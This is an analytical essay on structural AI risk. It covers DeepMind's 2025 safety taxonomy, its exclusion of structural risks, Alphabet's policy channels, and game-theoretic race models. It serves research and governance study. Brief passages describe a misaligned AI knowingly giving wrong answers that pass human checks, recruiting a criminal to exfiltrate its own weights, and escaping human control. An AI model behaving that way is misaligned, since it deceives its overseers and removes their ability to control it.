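# Structural AI risk in Google DeepMind's safety taxonomy and in Alphabet's policy positions

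## What is a structural risk, and what counts as a company policy position?

A structural risk from artificial intelligence is a harm that arises from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems, where changing any one of them would not have prevented it. The two best-known examples are race dynamics and gradual disempowerment, neither of which requires malicious intent or a malfunction. In race dynamics, competition rewards AI developers for moving faster and spending less on safety than any of them would choose alone. In gradual disempowerment, people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation.

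Google DeepMind is the AI laboratory owned by Alphabet, Google's parent company. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a paper by its researchers (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), names four areas of risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled people across a wide range of mental tasks. These are misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. The paper leaves structural risks out of scope, partly because addressing them often requires new norms or institutions. These come from legislatures, regulators, courts and agreements between companies. Alphabet tries to influence all of these, so what it asks for is relevant to the risks its researchers set aside.

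### Accidents, misuse and structure

The idea is six years older than the paper. In February 2019, Lawfare published *Thinking About Risks From AI*, by Remco Zwetsloot, then a doctoral student in political science at Yale, and Allan Dafoe, then director of the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford. At the time, analysts mostly divided AI risks into misuse, where people use AI unethically (for instance, by faking a video to disrupt politics), and accidents, where systems behave in unintended ways (for instance, a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and crashes). Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that both labels draw attention to the last step before the harm, although the chain of causes is often much longer. They argued that policy then concentrates on that step too, through guidelines for engineers, restrictions on dangerous technology and punishment for culprits.

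Their example was the European railway system before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments to decide on mobilisation quickly and all at once, which on one prominent reading contributed to the outbreak and scope of the war. Historians still argue over how much the railways mattered. If that reading is right, the railways contributed to the war even though they worked as intended and nobody misused them.

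People who think in terms of misuse or accidents look for the individual who could have made the harm much less likely by acting differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe instead assume that in many situations, changing one agent's behaviour would leave the level of risk about the same. They suggest that with an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set it off.

Influence runs in both directions, because AI can also change the structure. The essay's main example is nuclear deterrence. A state deters attack as long as enough of its weapons would survive a first strike for it to hit back. With AI, a rival might collect and process data well enough to track missiles and submarines that used to be safe. A state that fears losing its weapons this way has a reason to escalate first in a crisis, even if it only wants to defend itself. AI would have made the resulting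 war more likely even if no AI systems were used in it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe did not claim to know how plausible this was. They saw similar mechanisms in economic worries that AI could create monopolistic markets by favouring big companies, and displace workers by making it more attractive to replace labour with capital.

The structure also changes how people build and use AI. In early 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Later investigations showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an over-sensitive one would make the car look bad next to competitors' vehicles. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit.

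The Uber case doesn't fit the strict definition well, because one engineer who insisted on leaving the brake on might have prevented the fatal crash. That would have done less to prevent the next one, since anyone in that job would have faced the same pressures. Structural explanations are generally better at explaining how often a kind of harm happens than why a single instance did.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe reason that if one actor's restraint would change little, policy has to change the behavior of many actors at once. Within a country, legislatures, agencies and courts can do this through regulation and liability, though regulators often lack money and competence. No higher authority governs countries, and cooperation between them requires a shared definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw lines, a technical way to monitor compliance and the political means to punish violations.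 The essay's evidence that states can sometimes meet these demanding conditions consists of precedents such as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

### Blame and blurred edges

Four years later, the AI researcher David Krueger (2023) criticized the same split in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Krueger argued that the large majority of existential risk from AI (roughly, the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad) is structural, like climate change. In Krueger's view, calling a disaster an accident absolves developers who should have known better, and calling it misuse suggests that somebody wanted the outcome. Krueger thought that almost nobody wants to destroy the world, and that the main problem is people's willingness to accept some risk to everyone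 in return for a large personal benefit. After pushback, Krueger clarified that the main objection was to treating the two words as a dichotomy.

Some of that pushback was about English usage. Steven Byrnes, another participant, pointed out that people often get blamed for accidents, and wanted to keep distinguishing AI that does what its designers intended from AI that does what they never wanted. Byrnes still agreed that accident and misuse do not cover everything. Two countries at war might each use AI systems to win, and the systems might together kill everyone without an accident or, by Byrnes's definition, misuse on either side.

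Rohin Shah, later the lead author of the DeepMind paper, commented that people call the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX accidents and blame Boeing for them, whereas "structural" sounded to Shah as if "there was no specific person or organization that was in the wrong". Krueger called this a good point, but still thought "structural" often described reality better. Krueger worried that people who drop the structural framing would conclude that developers just need to be more careful, and would miss the incentives pushing developers to be less careful.

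Shah was right about the connotation, and it remains in the 2025 paper, where an overview describes structural risks as harms for which "no single agent is at fault". But a company can be at fault for a harm it could not prevent alone. It may be unable to end a race by dropping out, and may still deserve blame if it lobbies to keep the rules of the race weak.

It is also hard to say where the category stops. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a 2022 post by Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone, recommends treating structure primarily as a perspective one can take on any risk. On this view, one can ask how important structural causes are for a given risk, or how far that risk would fall if the actors' incentives changed, but it makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural. Even the Uber crash, according to the post, involved some incompetence as well as bad incentives.

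In a later comment on the *Clarifications* post, one of its authors went further, writing that when things go wrong, the cause is often a mixture of malice, incompetence and incentives. One could call a disaster structural if it is "mostly" about incentives, but the author thought it unclear what "mostly" means and had come to find the whole abstraction more confusing than helpful.

Writers have used the term "structural risk" loosely from early on. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which appeared five months after the Lawfare essay, already used "structural risks" for the broader impact of AI on society and social institutions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists a similar category, "systemic risks", alongside misuse and malfunctions. These risks arise from widespread deployment across society and the economy, so they overlap with structural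 risks but are not identical to them. A race between a few laboratories, for example, could push them all to cut corners before any of them had deployed anything widely.

The vagueness objection seems correct about whole disasters, but it is much weaker against claims about particular mechanisms. Researchers can investigate whether competition shortens safety testing, and whether a proposed rule would change that, without deciding how to classify any resulting disaster.

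### Who speaks for Alphabet

Alphabet's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* for 2025 describes the company as "a collection of businesses", of which Google is the largest. Google includes Search, YouTube, Android and a cloud computing business. Alphabet also owns companies outside Google, including Waymo, which runs self-driving taxis, and Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to search for new medicines. Google DeepMind develops the Gemini models used in many Google products. Sundar Pichai is chief executive of both Alphabet and Google.

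Google DeepMind's leadership changed in August 2026. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, told staff that Hassabis was giving up day-to-day management to become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, while continuing to lead Isomorphic Labs. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then chief technology officer, took over the laboratory as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai. Fortune (2026) noted that he did not receive a separate title as DeepMind's chief executive. Journalists still use "chief" as shorthand, as in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

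Google manages public policy through a separate reporting chain. According to its *Transparency* page, last updated in February 2026, Karan Bhatia heads government affairs and public policy and works with Kent Walker, the chief legal officer, who reports to Google's chief executive. A board committee of independent directors reviews the lobbying every year. Google lists neither Hassabis nor Kavukcuoglu in that chain, so a statement by either is weak evidence of what its lobbyists ask for.

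A policy position is what a company officially asks governments, courts or regulators to do or not to do. The clearest examples are documents Google or Alphabet submits or publishes in its own name, such as a response to a government consultation or a statement on a bill. Google also pays dues to trade associations but says its support does not mean it endorses their entire agenda, so an association's lobbying counts as Google's position only where Google adopts it.

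Court filings are also official, and the requests in them are specific because a judge may grant them. But lawyers write filings to win a particular case. An argument about competition in AI that helps Google against one plaintiff may not reflect its general view or be one it would make to a legislature. The orders Google asks a court to issue or refuse are therefore safer evidence of its position than the arguments it makes for them.

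Executives' personal statements are easier to mistake for company policy. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the rival developer Anthropic, published an essay arguing that AI companies need to pace the development of their models. Hassabis replied on X that the essay "points towards the right path forward", with details still to work through. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported for Axios that the four biggest AI labs had endorsed slower development. The report's evidence for Google DeepMind was one post by Hassabis, its chair, who had handed over daily control five weeks earlier. The post is good evidence of what Hassabis thinks, but it does not establish that Alphabet asked any government for anything. Staff sometimes make this distinction themselves. Shah, who heads AGI safety at Google DeepMind, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that "these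 opinions are mine alone".

Research papers are further still from policy, even when they describe a laboratory's own approach. The 2025 paper has 30 authors, including Dafoe, who helped introduce the idea of structural risk. A call for better governance in such a paper remains its authors' view until the company takes it to someone with the power to act on it.

### A test for policy positions

A policy position addresses a structural risk if it identifies the mechanism behind the harm and supports a measure that changes incentives for more than one actor. It works against reducing the risk if it opposes such a measure or strengthens the mechanism. All other positions count as silent on the risk.

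The requirement of more than one actor comes from Zwetsloot and Dafoe's counterfactual. Suppose a company tells a legislature that competition pushes developers to shorten safety testing, and asks for a law that makes every large developer test its models before release. That position addresses race dynamics. A company that lobbies to remove the testing requirement works against reducing the risk, and so does one that asks for public money, with no safety conditions attached, to get ahead of a rival. A company that only promises to test its own models may do a lot of good, but it takes no position on the structural risk, because its rivals face the same incentives as before.

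Under this test, a company gets credit only if it names the mechanism, but its opposition counts regardless of the reasons it gives. A developer that supports a useful national rule only to escape a patchwork of state laws therefore gets no credit. This is a little harsh, since the rule would work just as well, but the test is strict because a company can easily express general support for safety. A position that "works against" a measure isn't necessarily wrong, since a bill might slow a race and still be so badly drafted that a reasonable person would oppose it.

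Many positions will be mixed. One submission might support binding standards for all developers and also ask for protection from liability, and it is better to judge the two requests separately than to average them. A single measure can also reduce one risk while increasing another. For example, legally permitting competitors to slow down together could ease a race but leave a few companies with more control over the technology.

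The hardest conclusion to support is that a company is silent on a structural risk. On its policy page, Google says it "supports flexible policies that drive innovation while providing appropriate safeguards" for AI. That sentence mentions no mechanism or particular measure, so on its own it doesn't address any structural risk. To conclude that Google is silent, one would also have to search its consultation responses, testimony and court filings.

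## Why did Google DeepMind's 2025 paper leave structural risks out?

Shah and colleagues wrote their paper to plan for severe harm from AGI, meaning incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity. A fatal self-driving car crash falls below that threshold, because human drivers already cause fatal crashes regularly, and a permanent global catastrophe clearly exceeds it. They think society, not Google DeepMind, should decide which harms in between count as severe. Their reference point is AI that performs at least as well as the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They are very uncertain about timing but find it plausible that developers will build powerful systems by 2030.

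They consider four ways such harm could come about:

- Misuse: a user deliberately has an AI system cause harm against the developer's intent, as when a hacker uses one to attack critical infrastructure.
- Misalignment: an AI system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. For example, it might give answers that it knows are wrong but that hold up when people check them.
- Mistakes: an AI system causes harm through a short series of outputs without knowing that it will. One that runs a power grid might burn out a transmission line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance.
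- Structural risks: changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented the harm.

The paper's extended abstract gives an example for every risk area except structural risks. The main text has about 14 pages on defences against misuse, almost 40 on misalignment and about one on structural risks.

### Grouping risks by remedy

Shah and colleagues group risks by which defences would work against them. Misuse and misalignment are separate areas because keeping a dangerous capability away from a malicious user takes different methods from overseeing an AI system that may itself be hostile. Shah and colleagues add that the four areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". For example, a misaligned AI system might recruit a criminal to help it steal its own weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. In that case, Shah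 and colleagues would mainly combine the defences for both areas.

This way of sorting risks splits up some familiar topics. The first International AI Safety Report, from 2025, treats loss of control as one category, but Shah and his co-authors divide it among three. They classify it as misuse if someone intentionally lets an AI system escape human control, and as misalignment if the system escapes against its developer's wishes. They classify it as a structural risk if people gradually hand over so much to AI systems that they lose control without any system trying to take it. The paper therefore covers two routes to losing control and leaves out the third, which includes gradual disempowerment.

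A footnote further widens the structural category to include most failures of "multi-multi alignment", a term that Andrew Critch and David Krueger used in 2020 for the problem of getting many AI systems to serve many people. Shah and colleagues would class most of these failures as primarily structural because they count harm as misalignment only if an AI system knowingly goes against its developer's intent. For example, two hostile governments might each use an AI negotiator that does exactly what its developer intended, and their bargaining could still lead to war. Neither negotiator would be misaligned in the paper's sense. The paper therefore leaves out much of what other researchers call alignment, even though that is its main subject.

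### Two definitions that don't quite match

Section 4.4 defines structural risks differently from the extended abstract, as harms that no human or AI intends and whose cause extends over so long a period that "in principle there is plenty of time to counteract it". The lack of intent distinguishes them from misuse and misalignment, and the long duration distinguishes them from mistakes, which the paper limits to outputs produced so quickly that the surrounding society stays roughly the same. This definition doesn't depend on whether one actor could have prevented the harm.

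Shah and colleagues then list examples at three levels, noting that these may or may not count as severe harm:

- Individual: AI entertainment and companions could distract people from more genuine pursuits and relationships. People could lose their sense of achievement as AI does more of their work, and could struggle to know what to trust if AI generates most information.
- Societal: AI systems could take over political and economic responsibilities until humanity gradually loses control. Misinformation and inequality could strain democracies, while AI surveillance helps dictatorships last. Reliance on a single AI assistant for moral decisions could lock in people's values. AI systems might also be conscious, which would raise the question of how to treat them.
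- Global: AI could upset the balance between attack and defence, for instance by making it easier to deny responsibility for an attack.

For gradual loss of control, they cite the 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues that introduced the term "gradual disempowerment".

Several of these examples fit the definitions badly. A dictator who uses AI surveillance to stay in power intends the result. If everyone relied on the same assistant for moral advice, its developer could reduce the danger by changing that assistant, although a competitor's might take its place. Whether AI systems are conscious has little to do with interactions between them. The list seems to be mainly serious problems left over from the other three areas.

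The two definitions can also classify fast crises differently. In a nuclear crisis like the one Zwetsloot and Dafoe imagined, both states may feel pressure to escalate first. This fits the extended abstract's definition well, since neither state can remove the danger alone. Under Section 4.4, the classification depends on whether the cause is the crisis, which might last days, or the technology that made both states nervous, which took years to develop.

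None of the four risk areas fully covers power concentration. "An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" notes in its section on misuse that automation could concentrate power in the hands of whoever controls AI systems, because a bad actor would need less help from other people. But it defines misuse as something a user does against the developer's intent. A developer that used its own AI to seize power would not be misusing it by that definition, and the AI would not be misaligned or mistaken. The harm wouldn't be structural either, since one company intended it and could have prevented it. The paper doesn't claim that its areas are exhaustive, but this is a large gap in a list of ways AI could severely harm humanity.

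### Where developer races appear

Races between AI developers closely fit the extended abstract's definition of structural risk, but Section 4.4 does not list them. Shah and colleagues discuss competition elsewhere. In the extended abstract, they call for governance work to build broader consensus on standards and prevent "a potential race to the bottom on safety". In the introduction, they discuss "race dynamics" and say that if an incautious developer races ahead, restraint from the others "may not accomplish very much". They leave the issue out of scope because it requires wider societal engagement and their subject is Google DeepMind's approach.

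Competition comes up again in Section 4.3, on mistakes. The authors think mistakes are most likely to cause severe harm in scientific research, where an AI system might develop a dangerous technology without realising it, and in military use, where competitive pressure could lead armed forces to deploy AI despite the risks. Here the race is between militaries, and the authors treat it as a source of mistakes.

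The introduction's sentence about restraint is very close to the definition of a structural risk, a harm that changing one developer's behaviour would not have prevented. The paper excludes races as a governance issue, but its definition of structural risk would exclude them too, so the practical result is the same. However, a reader who turns to Section 4.4 to see what the paper omits will find AI companions and deniable attacks, but not races, the structural risk in which Google DeepMind itself takes part. That may just reflect how the 30 authors divided up the writing.

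### Do the reasons hold up?

Shah and colleagues exclude structural risks, which they call "a much bigger category", because these risks are hard to address. They don't argue that structural risks are unlikely. They also leave out mistakes, because they believe severe harm from mistakes is significantly less likely than from misuse or misalignment. They still suggest four defences against mistakes: making AI more capable, keeping it out of situations with extreme stakes, checking its actions before they take effect, and deploying it in stages.

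The exclusion also fits poorly with the paper's general approach to postponing risks. The authors think research on a risk can either start now or wait for more evidence about the capabilities behind it. Waiting suits risks that depend on capabilities not yet on the horizon, because the authors expect progress to be gradual enough for researchers to see those capabilities coming. But competition between developers doesn't depend on new capabilities. More evidence about structural risks would be useful, but the authors don't cite a lack of it as their reason for waiting.

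The paper gives four other reasons, two in the extended abstract and two in Section 4.4. One is that each structural risk often needs its own approach. This is true of the paper's examples, since a remedy for dependence on AI companions would do nothing about deniable attacks. The paper also groups risks into areas by similarity of remedy, so problems that each need their own remedy don't really form an area. That is a reason not to cover all structural risks together, but it doesn't explain why a 145-page paper couldn't examine one or two. For races, the paper's call for shared standards already offered a starting point.

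Shah and colleagues also argue that structural risks are much harder for an AI developer to address, because the solutions often require new norms or institutions. This is the most convincing of the four reasons, at least for problems like inequality, but it applies to misuse too. They admit in their discussion of limitations that if one developer blocks dangerous uses and others don't, an attacker can switch to a less secure system. One system's safety controls would not have prevented that harm, so it meets their own test for a structural risk. They sensibly worked on misuse anyway, because a developer's safeguards are still a necessary part of the solution. They could likewise have asked what a developer can contribute to slowing a race. Whether developers should take on such problems or leave them to governments is a separate question.

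Google DeepMind's 2025 paper also says, in Section 4.4, that deciding what counts as a solution may require a broader political discussion. The paper is right that an AI company should not decide alone how much inequality a country should accept, or which values an assistant should promote. But it also leaves society to decide what counts as severe harm, and Google DeepMind still works on misuse and misalignment. A developer could also inform the political discussion, for example by measuring how much its users depend on its assistant, without deciding how much dependence is too much.

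Google DeepMind's last reason is that a single technical solution is unlikely to work for all or most structural risks. That's surely correct, but the company doesn't expect a single solution to misuse or misalignment either. Against misuse, it combines safety training, monitoring, access restrictions and security. In his newsletter *Import AI 407*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark compared the paper's strategy to stacking slices of Swiss cheese, where each slice has holes but enough layers together can control the risk. Structural risks would probably need layers too, with more of those layers coming from outside the laboratory.

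### Is there plenty of time?

In Section 4.4, Shah and colleagues assume that people have time to counteract structural risks, but elsewhere they plan for a future in which time is short. One of their five core assumptions is that AI could plausibly accelerate its own development by automating research. Better AI would do more research, which would produce still better AI. They warn that this could leave "very little calendar time" to notice problems and react.

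Part of their case comes from a growth model in economics. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software and *I* the effort that goes into improving it. The model assumes that efficiency grows at the rate

(d*A*/d*t*) / *A* = θ · *I*^λ · *A*^(−β)

where θ is a constant, λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how much harder improvements become as the software gets better. If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, effort rises in proportion to *A*. The growth rate itself then keeps rising whenever λ/β is greater than 1.

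DeepMind's authors rely on a 2024 study by Ege Erdil and colleagues, which estimated this ratio at 0.83 for computer chess, with a standard error of 0.15. In other fields, including computer vision and reinforcement learning, the median estimate was above 1, but not significantly so. The model also ignores the chips that researchers need for experiments, which makes runaway growth look easier than it is. It assumes that the number of chips stays fixed, which makes runaway growth look harder than it is. DeepMind's authors consider the evidence inconclusive but want to be prepared.

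By late 2026, some of this feedback had begun. In an interview published on 29 November, Kavukcuoglu said recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help researchers build the next generation of systems, was a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. The News International reported that Google had launched four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, and that the share of code changes with roughly 75% AI involvement had risen from about 44% in April to 91% in September.

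That doesn't mean the time has already run out. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development. It also found that AI is automating some components of the work while humans remain involved. These findings are compatible with Kavukcuoglu's remark if AI does more of the work but people still set the pace, and about 88% of code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions. Still, the head of the laboratory now says that something the 2025 paper treated as a plausible future is already a cause of progress.

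Whether a fast race fits Section 4.4 depends on what one sees as its cause. The incentives behind a race build up over years, and the paper's introduction cites academic work on AI races from 2016 and 2018, so in that sense people have had plenty of time. But automated research might compress the decisive stage of a race into a few months. If that stage is the cause, the race fits none of the paper's categories. It isn't a structural risk under Section 4.4. It isn't a mistake either, because it involves far more than a short series of outputs, and it doesn't require a malicious user or a misaligned AI system.

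It seems fairer to count the incentives as the cause, but this undermines the case for waiting, because the time to act would come mostly before the race speeds up, and new norms and institutions often take years to build. Shah and colleagues want to handle acceleration by also using AI to speed up safety research. That might help researchers keep up, but it's much less clear that it would help a legislature pass a law or rival countries agree on a treaty.

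### How far better alignment helps

"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" does claim that its technical work would help somewhat with structural risks. According to the paper, if developers can train models towards arbitrary targets, governments can regulate models to "fuzzy specifications", meaning requirements that are too vague to write down as exact rules. For example, a legislature might want to stop AI companions from making their users more isolated. No simple filter can express that requirement, so the law would achieve little unless developers knew how to train a model to comply with it.

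This argument is good but limited, because somebody still has to write the rule and enforce it against every developer, which the paper doesn't discuss. Arbitrary targets also include bad ones, so a dictatorship could train its surveillance systems to be more loyal. Companies would also have more reason to replace staff with AI that reliably does what they want. Better alignment could therefore make some of the problems in Section 4.4 worse, while giving regulators a tool against others.

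Alignment tests would also not reveal whether a structural risk is growing. Shah and colleagues explain that examining a model is enough to assess misalignment on specific inputs, but that assessing misuse, mistakes and structural risks requires examining the wider setting in which people use it. For example, a laboratory could find nothing wrong with any of its models while its customers were becoming too dependent on them.

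### What a technical paper can leave out

The simplest defence of the omission is that the paper's title restricts it to *technical* safety and security. Researchers can reasonably limit a paper to problems they know how to work on, and a rushed chapter on treaties would probably have added little. Shah and colleagues also describe technical work as "only half of the picture", call governance "equally if not more important" and acknowledge the lack of an approach to structural risks as one of the paper's limitations.

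That justifies the narrow scope, but not the reassurance that there is plenty of time or the omission of developer races from Section 4.4. The paper's short conclusion also returns to misuse and misalignment without reminding readers that structural risks remain unaddressed.

The laboratory's announcement was less clear than the paper about the omission. In *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025) wrote that they were exploring all four areas, "with a deeper focus on misuse and misalignment". Someone who read only the announcement would expect the paper to cover the other two areas briefly, but it sets both aside. The announcement also calls a coordinated international approach to governance critical, but doesn't connect this to structural risks.

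Two early write-ups missed the exclusion. According to Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says*, the paper covers the concerns in each category and "offers ways to reduce the risks", including policy changes. The paper barely does this for structural risks, which the article described as harm from interacting AI agents, without mentioning people or companies. Clark summarised structural risks as "Conflicting incentives", credited the paper with a detailed set of interventions for the four classes of risk and found nothing in it too surprising. Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder and one of the paper's authors, told Axios that AGI "can and should be regulated", but the article doesn't mention any specific rule he supported.

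## How does competition make AI developers less careful?

Shah and colleagues warn of a race to the bottom on safety, but they don't explain in detail how one happens. Such a race can happen between just two developers, even if neither is reckless.

### Two firms and one prize

Suppose two firms are racing to build a powerful AI system. The first to finish wins a prize worth 100, unless its system causes a disaster, which leaves both firms with nothing. Each firm can be careful or rush. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time. If only one rushes, it wins 90% of the time. A careful winner's system causes a disaster 1% of the time, and a rushed winner's system 10% of the time. On average, a firm can expect these payoffs:

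| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Firm is careful | 49.5 | 9.9 |
| Firm rushes | 81 | 45 |

The 81, for example, is the prize of 100 multiplied by a 90% chance of winning and a 90% chance of avoiding disaster. Rushing gives a firm a higher expected payoff whatever its rival does, so two firms that care only about their own payoffs will both rush. Each then has an expected payoff of 45, compared with 49.5 if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The public does worse than the firms, because its risk of disaster rises from 1% to 10% and it has no share in the prize.

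Suppose one firm's managers decide to be careful anyway. Their rival then wins nine times out of ten, so the total risk falls only from 10% to 9.1%, while the careful firm's expected payoff drops from 45 to 9.9. The problem is structural because one developer can give up most of its expected payoff and barely reduce the risk.

The firms' fear of disaster does little to stop them from rushing. A firm with a careful rival does better by rushing until a rushed system has a 45% chance of causing a disaster.

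### Hostility, secrecy and the number of rivals

Real developers differ in ability and have more than two levels of caution to choose from. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models both features. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Capability mostly decides the race when μ is large, but when μ is small a weak team can overtake a stronger one by choosing a lower safety level.

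A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures hostility between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins if *e* = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* = 1. For the two firms above, *e* = 1, because the loser gets nothing whether its rival succeeds or a disaster occurs.

Armstrong and his co-authors look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. In their simplest case, no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/μ, and winning in a rival's place is worth *s*·*e* to it. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

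*s* = μ / (*e*·*n*)

or at full safety, if the formula gives more than 1. More hostility and more teams therefore both mean less safety.

The paper also solves the cases where each team knows its own capability and where every team knows everyone's. With μ set to 2, its formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
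|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In this model, reducing hostility between teams never makes a race more dangerous, but adding teams usually does. The exception can occur when each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a larger field makes a weak winner less likely. If skill matters enough, this outweighs the effect of the extra competition. The model leaves out the power that a sole surviving developer would have, which complicates any lesson for antitrust policy.

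Surprisingly, AI development is safest when teams don't know one another's capabilities. When they do know, how careful the leader is depends on its lead over the runner-up, so a team with a narrow lead takes very little care. This complicates policy because many safety rules call for developers to disclose what their models can do.

Armstrong's result looks fragile in light of later work, so it is a poor argument against transparency in general. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states racing to use a dangerous military technology. In the model, states that learn they are far apart compete less, while those that learn they are close cut safety drastically. Overall, public information is less risky than private information, except where a small lead makes victory much more likely.

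### When safer technology raises the risk

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which competitors can wait. Two states gradually learn more about a technology and repeatedly decide whether to deploy it now or learn to make it safer first. Using a more powerful version improves a state's chance of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt winner and loser alike.

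Whether a closer race is more dangerous depends on how hostile the two states are and how big the gap between them is. If hostility is moderate, or the trailing state has little chance of winning, it holds back until it catches up, and the risk rises when it does. If hostility is high and the gap is smaller, the trailing state gambles on technology it doesn't yet understand. Catching up then lowers the risk, because the state can compete without gambling.

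The model's other surprising result is that making a technology safer can increase the total risk. Suppose that in the two-firm example, a rushed system causes a disaster half the time. If both firms are careful, each expects 49.5 and would get only 45 by rushing, so neither rushes and the total risk stays at 1%. If researchers then halve the danger of a rushed system to 25%, rushing against a careful rival is worth 67.5, so both firms rush and the total risk rises to 25%. Further research would reduce it again, but it wouldn't return to 1% until rushing was as safe as being careful.

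Nobody has measured how large this effect is among AI developers, and it may be small. But it matters for the 2025 paper, which concentrates on technical defences. A better defence makes any given system safer, and developers may respond to it by releasing systems they would otherwise have held back.

### Customers, courts and reputation

One objection is that markets and courts also give companies reasons to be careful. Drug companies, like AI developers, want to reach the market first, yet they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, a 2019 OpenAI paper by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, attributes this mainly to regulation, liability and market pressure, which make companies in established industries bear more of the cost of their failures.

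Askell and colleagues argue that these incentives are probably weaker in AI. Customers, developers and regulators all struggle to judge how safe a complex model is. Many of the people a system harms never bought it. A company can also move to another country to avoid strict rules, and it can't pay for damage worth more than everything it owns.

Firms' inability to pay is a serious problem for liability. Suppose a court in the two-firm example made a firm pay damages whenever its system caused a disaster. If its rival were careful, a firm would still do better by rushing unless the damages exceeded about 371, almost four times the prize. A firm that has lost everything in the disaster can't pay that. Liability should work much better for frequent, smaller harms, which companies survive and learn from.

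The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, treat AI races as an old problem with known solutions. Steamboat operators, meatpackers, mining companies and clothing manufacturers all raced to the bottom on safety because they could push the costs onto others. The races ended once regulation made companies bear those costs.

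Narayanan and Kapoor's main example from AI is self-driving cars. Alphabet's Waymo has a reputation for caution and leads on safety. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. They think safety helped cause these outcomes. Four companies, including Tesla, are a small sample, but licensing gave regulators a way to punish carelessness before it became normal.

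This may not carry over to the most capable AI models. The public can usually see when a self-driving car has crashed and who made it. Researchers still dispute which harms social media's recommendation algorithms caused. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that competition from TikTok pushed rivals to rely more heavily on such algorithms. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. They exclude military AI and worry less about races to develop AI than about races to deploy it. If a developer's first serious accident is severe, regulators won't have had a series of smaller accidents to learn from.

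Their history is consistent with the race models, because each of those industries became safer when somebody changed the incentives for every company in it. The disagreement is about where to apply the rules. Narayanan and Kapoor want regulators to focus on how each sector uses AI, whereas someone worried about a race to build the most capable model would also want rules for developers.

Another objection is that the prize may be smaller than the models assume. *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of electricity. Thomas Edison got rich, but his descendants don't rule the world, and every developed country now has electricity. If AI is no more important than electricity, a country loses little by coming second. This is a good reply to governments that refuse to slow down for fear of losing to China. It is less reassuring about companies,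 because the chance to get as rich as Edison is enough to make a firm hurry.

A company might also do better by coming second, because it can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. Askell and colleagues concede that these advantages sometimes outweigh those of being first. Their argument assumes that leading brings at least a moderate reward. It doesn't assume that the race ends, since companies can compete indefinitely just to stay ahead.

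### Do people and companies behave this way?

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested the idea on people. Pairs of participants played for at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of the game ending after each extra round. In every round, a safe choice moved a player forward 1 step. An unsafe choice moved the player 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff, but raised that player's risk of a setback after winning or tying. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

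The results did not support the researchers' original predictions. People facing a maximum risk of 90% played no more safely than those facing 60%, and participants' general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. Fernández Domingos and Han then searched 2,888 decisions by 338 participants for other patterns. The most reliable predictor was the rival's last move, with people more likely to choose the unsafe option if their rival had just chosen it. Those who had fallen behind also took more risks, though the statistical support for this was weaker.

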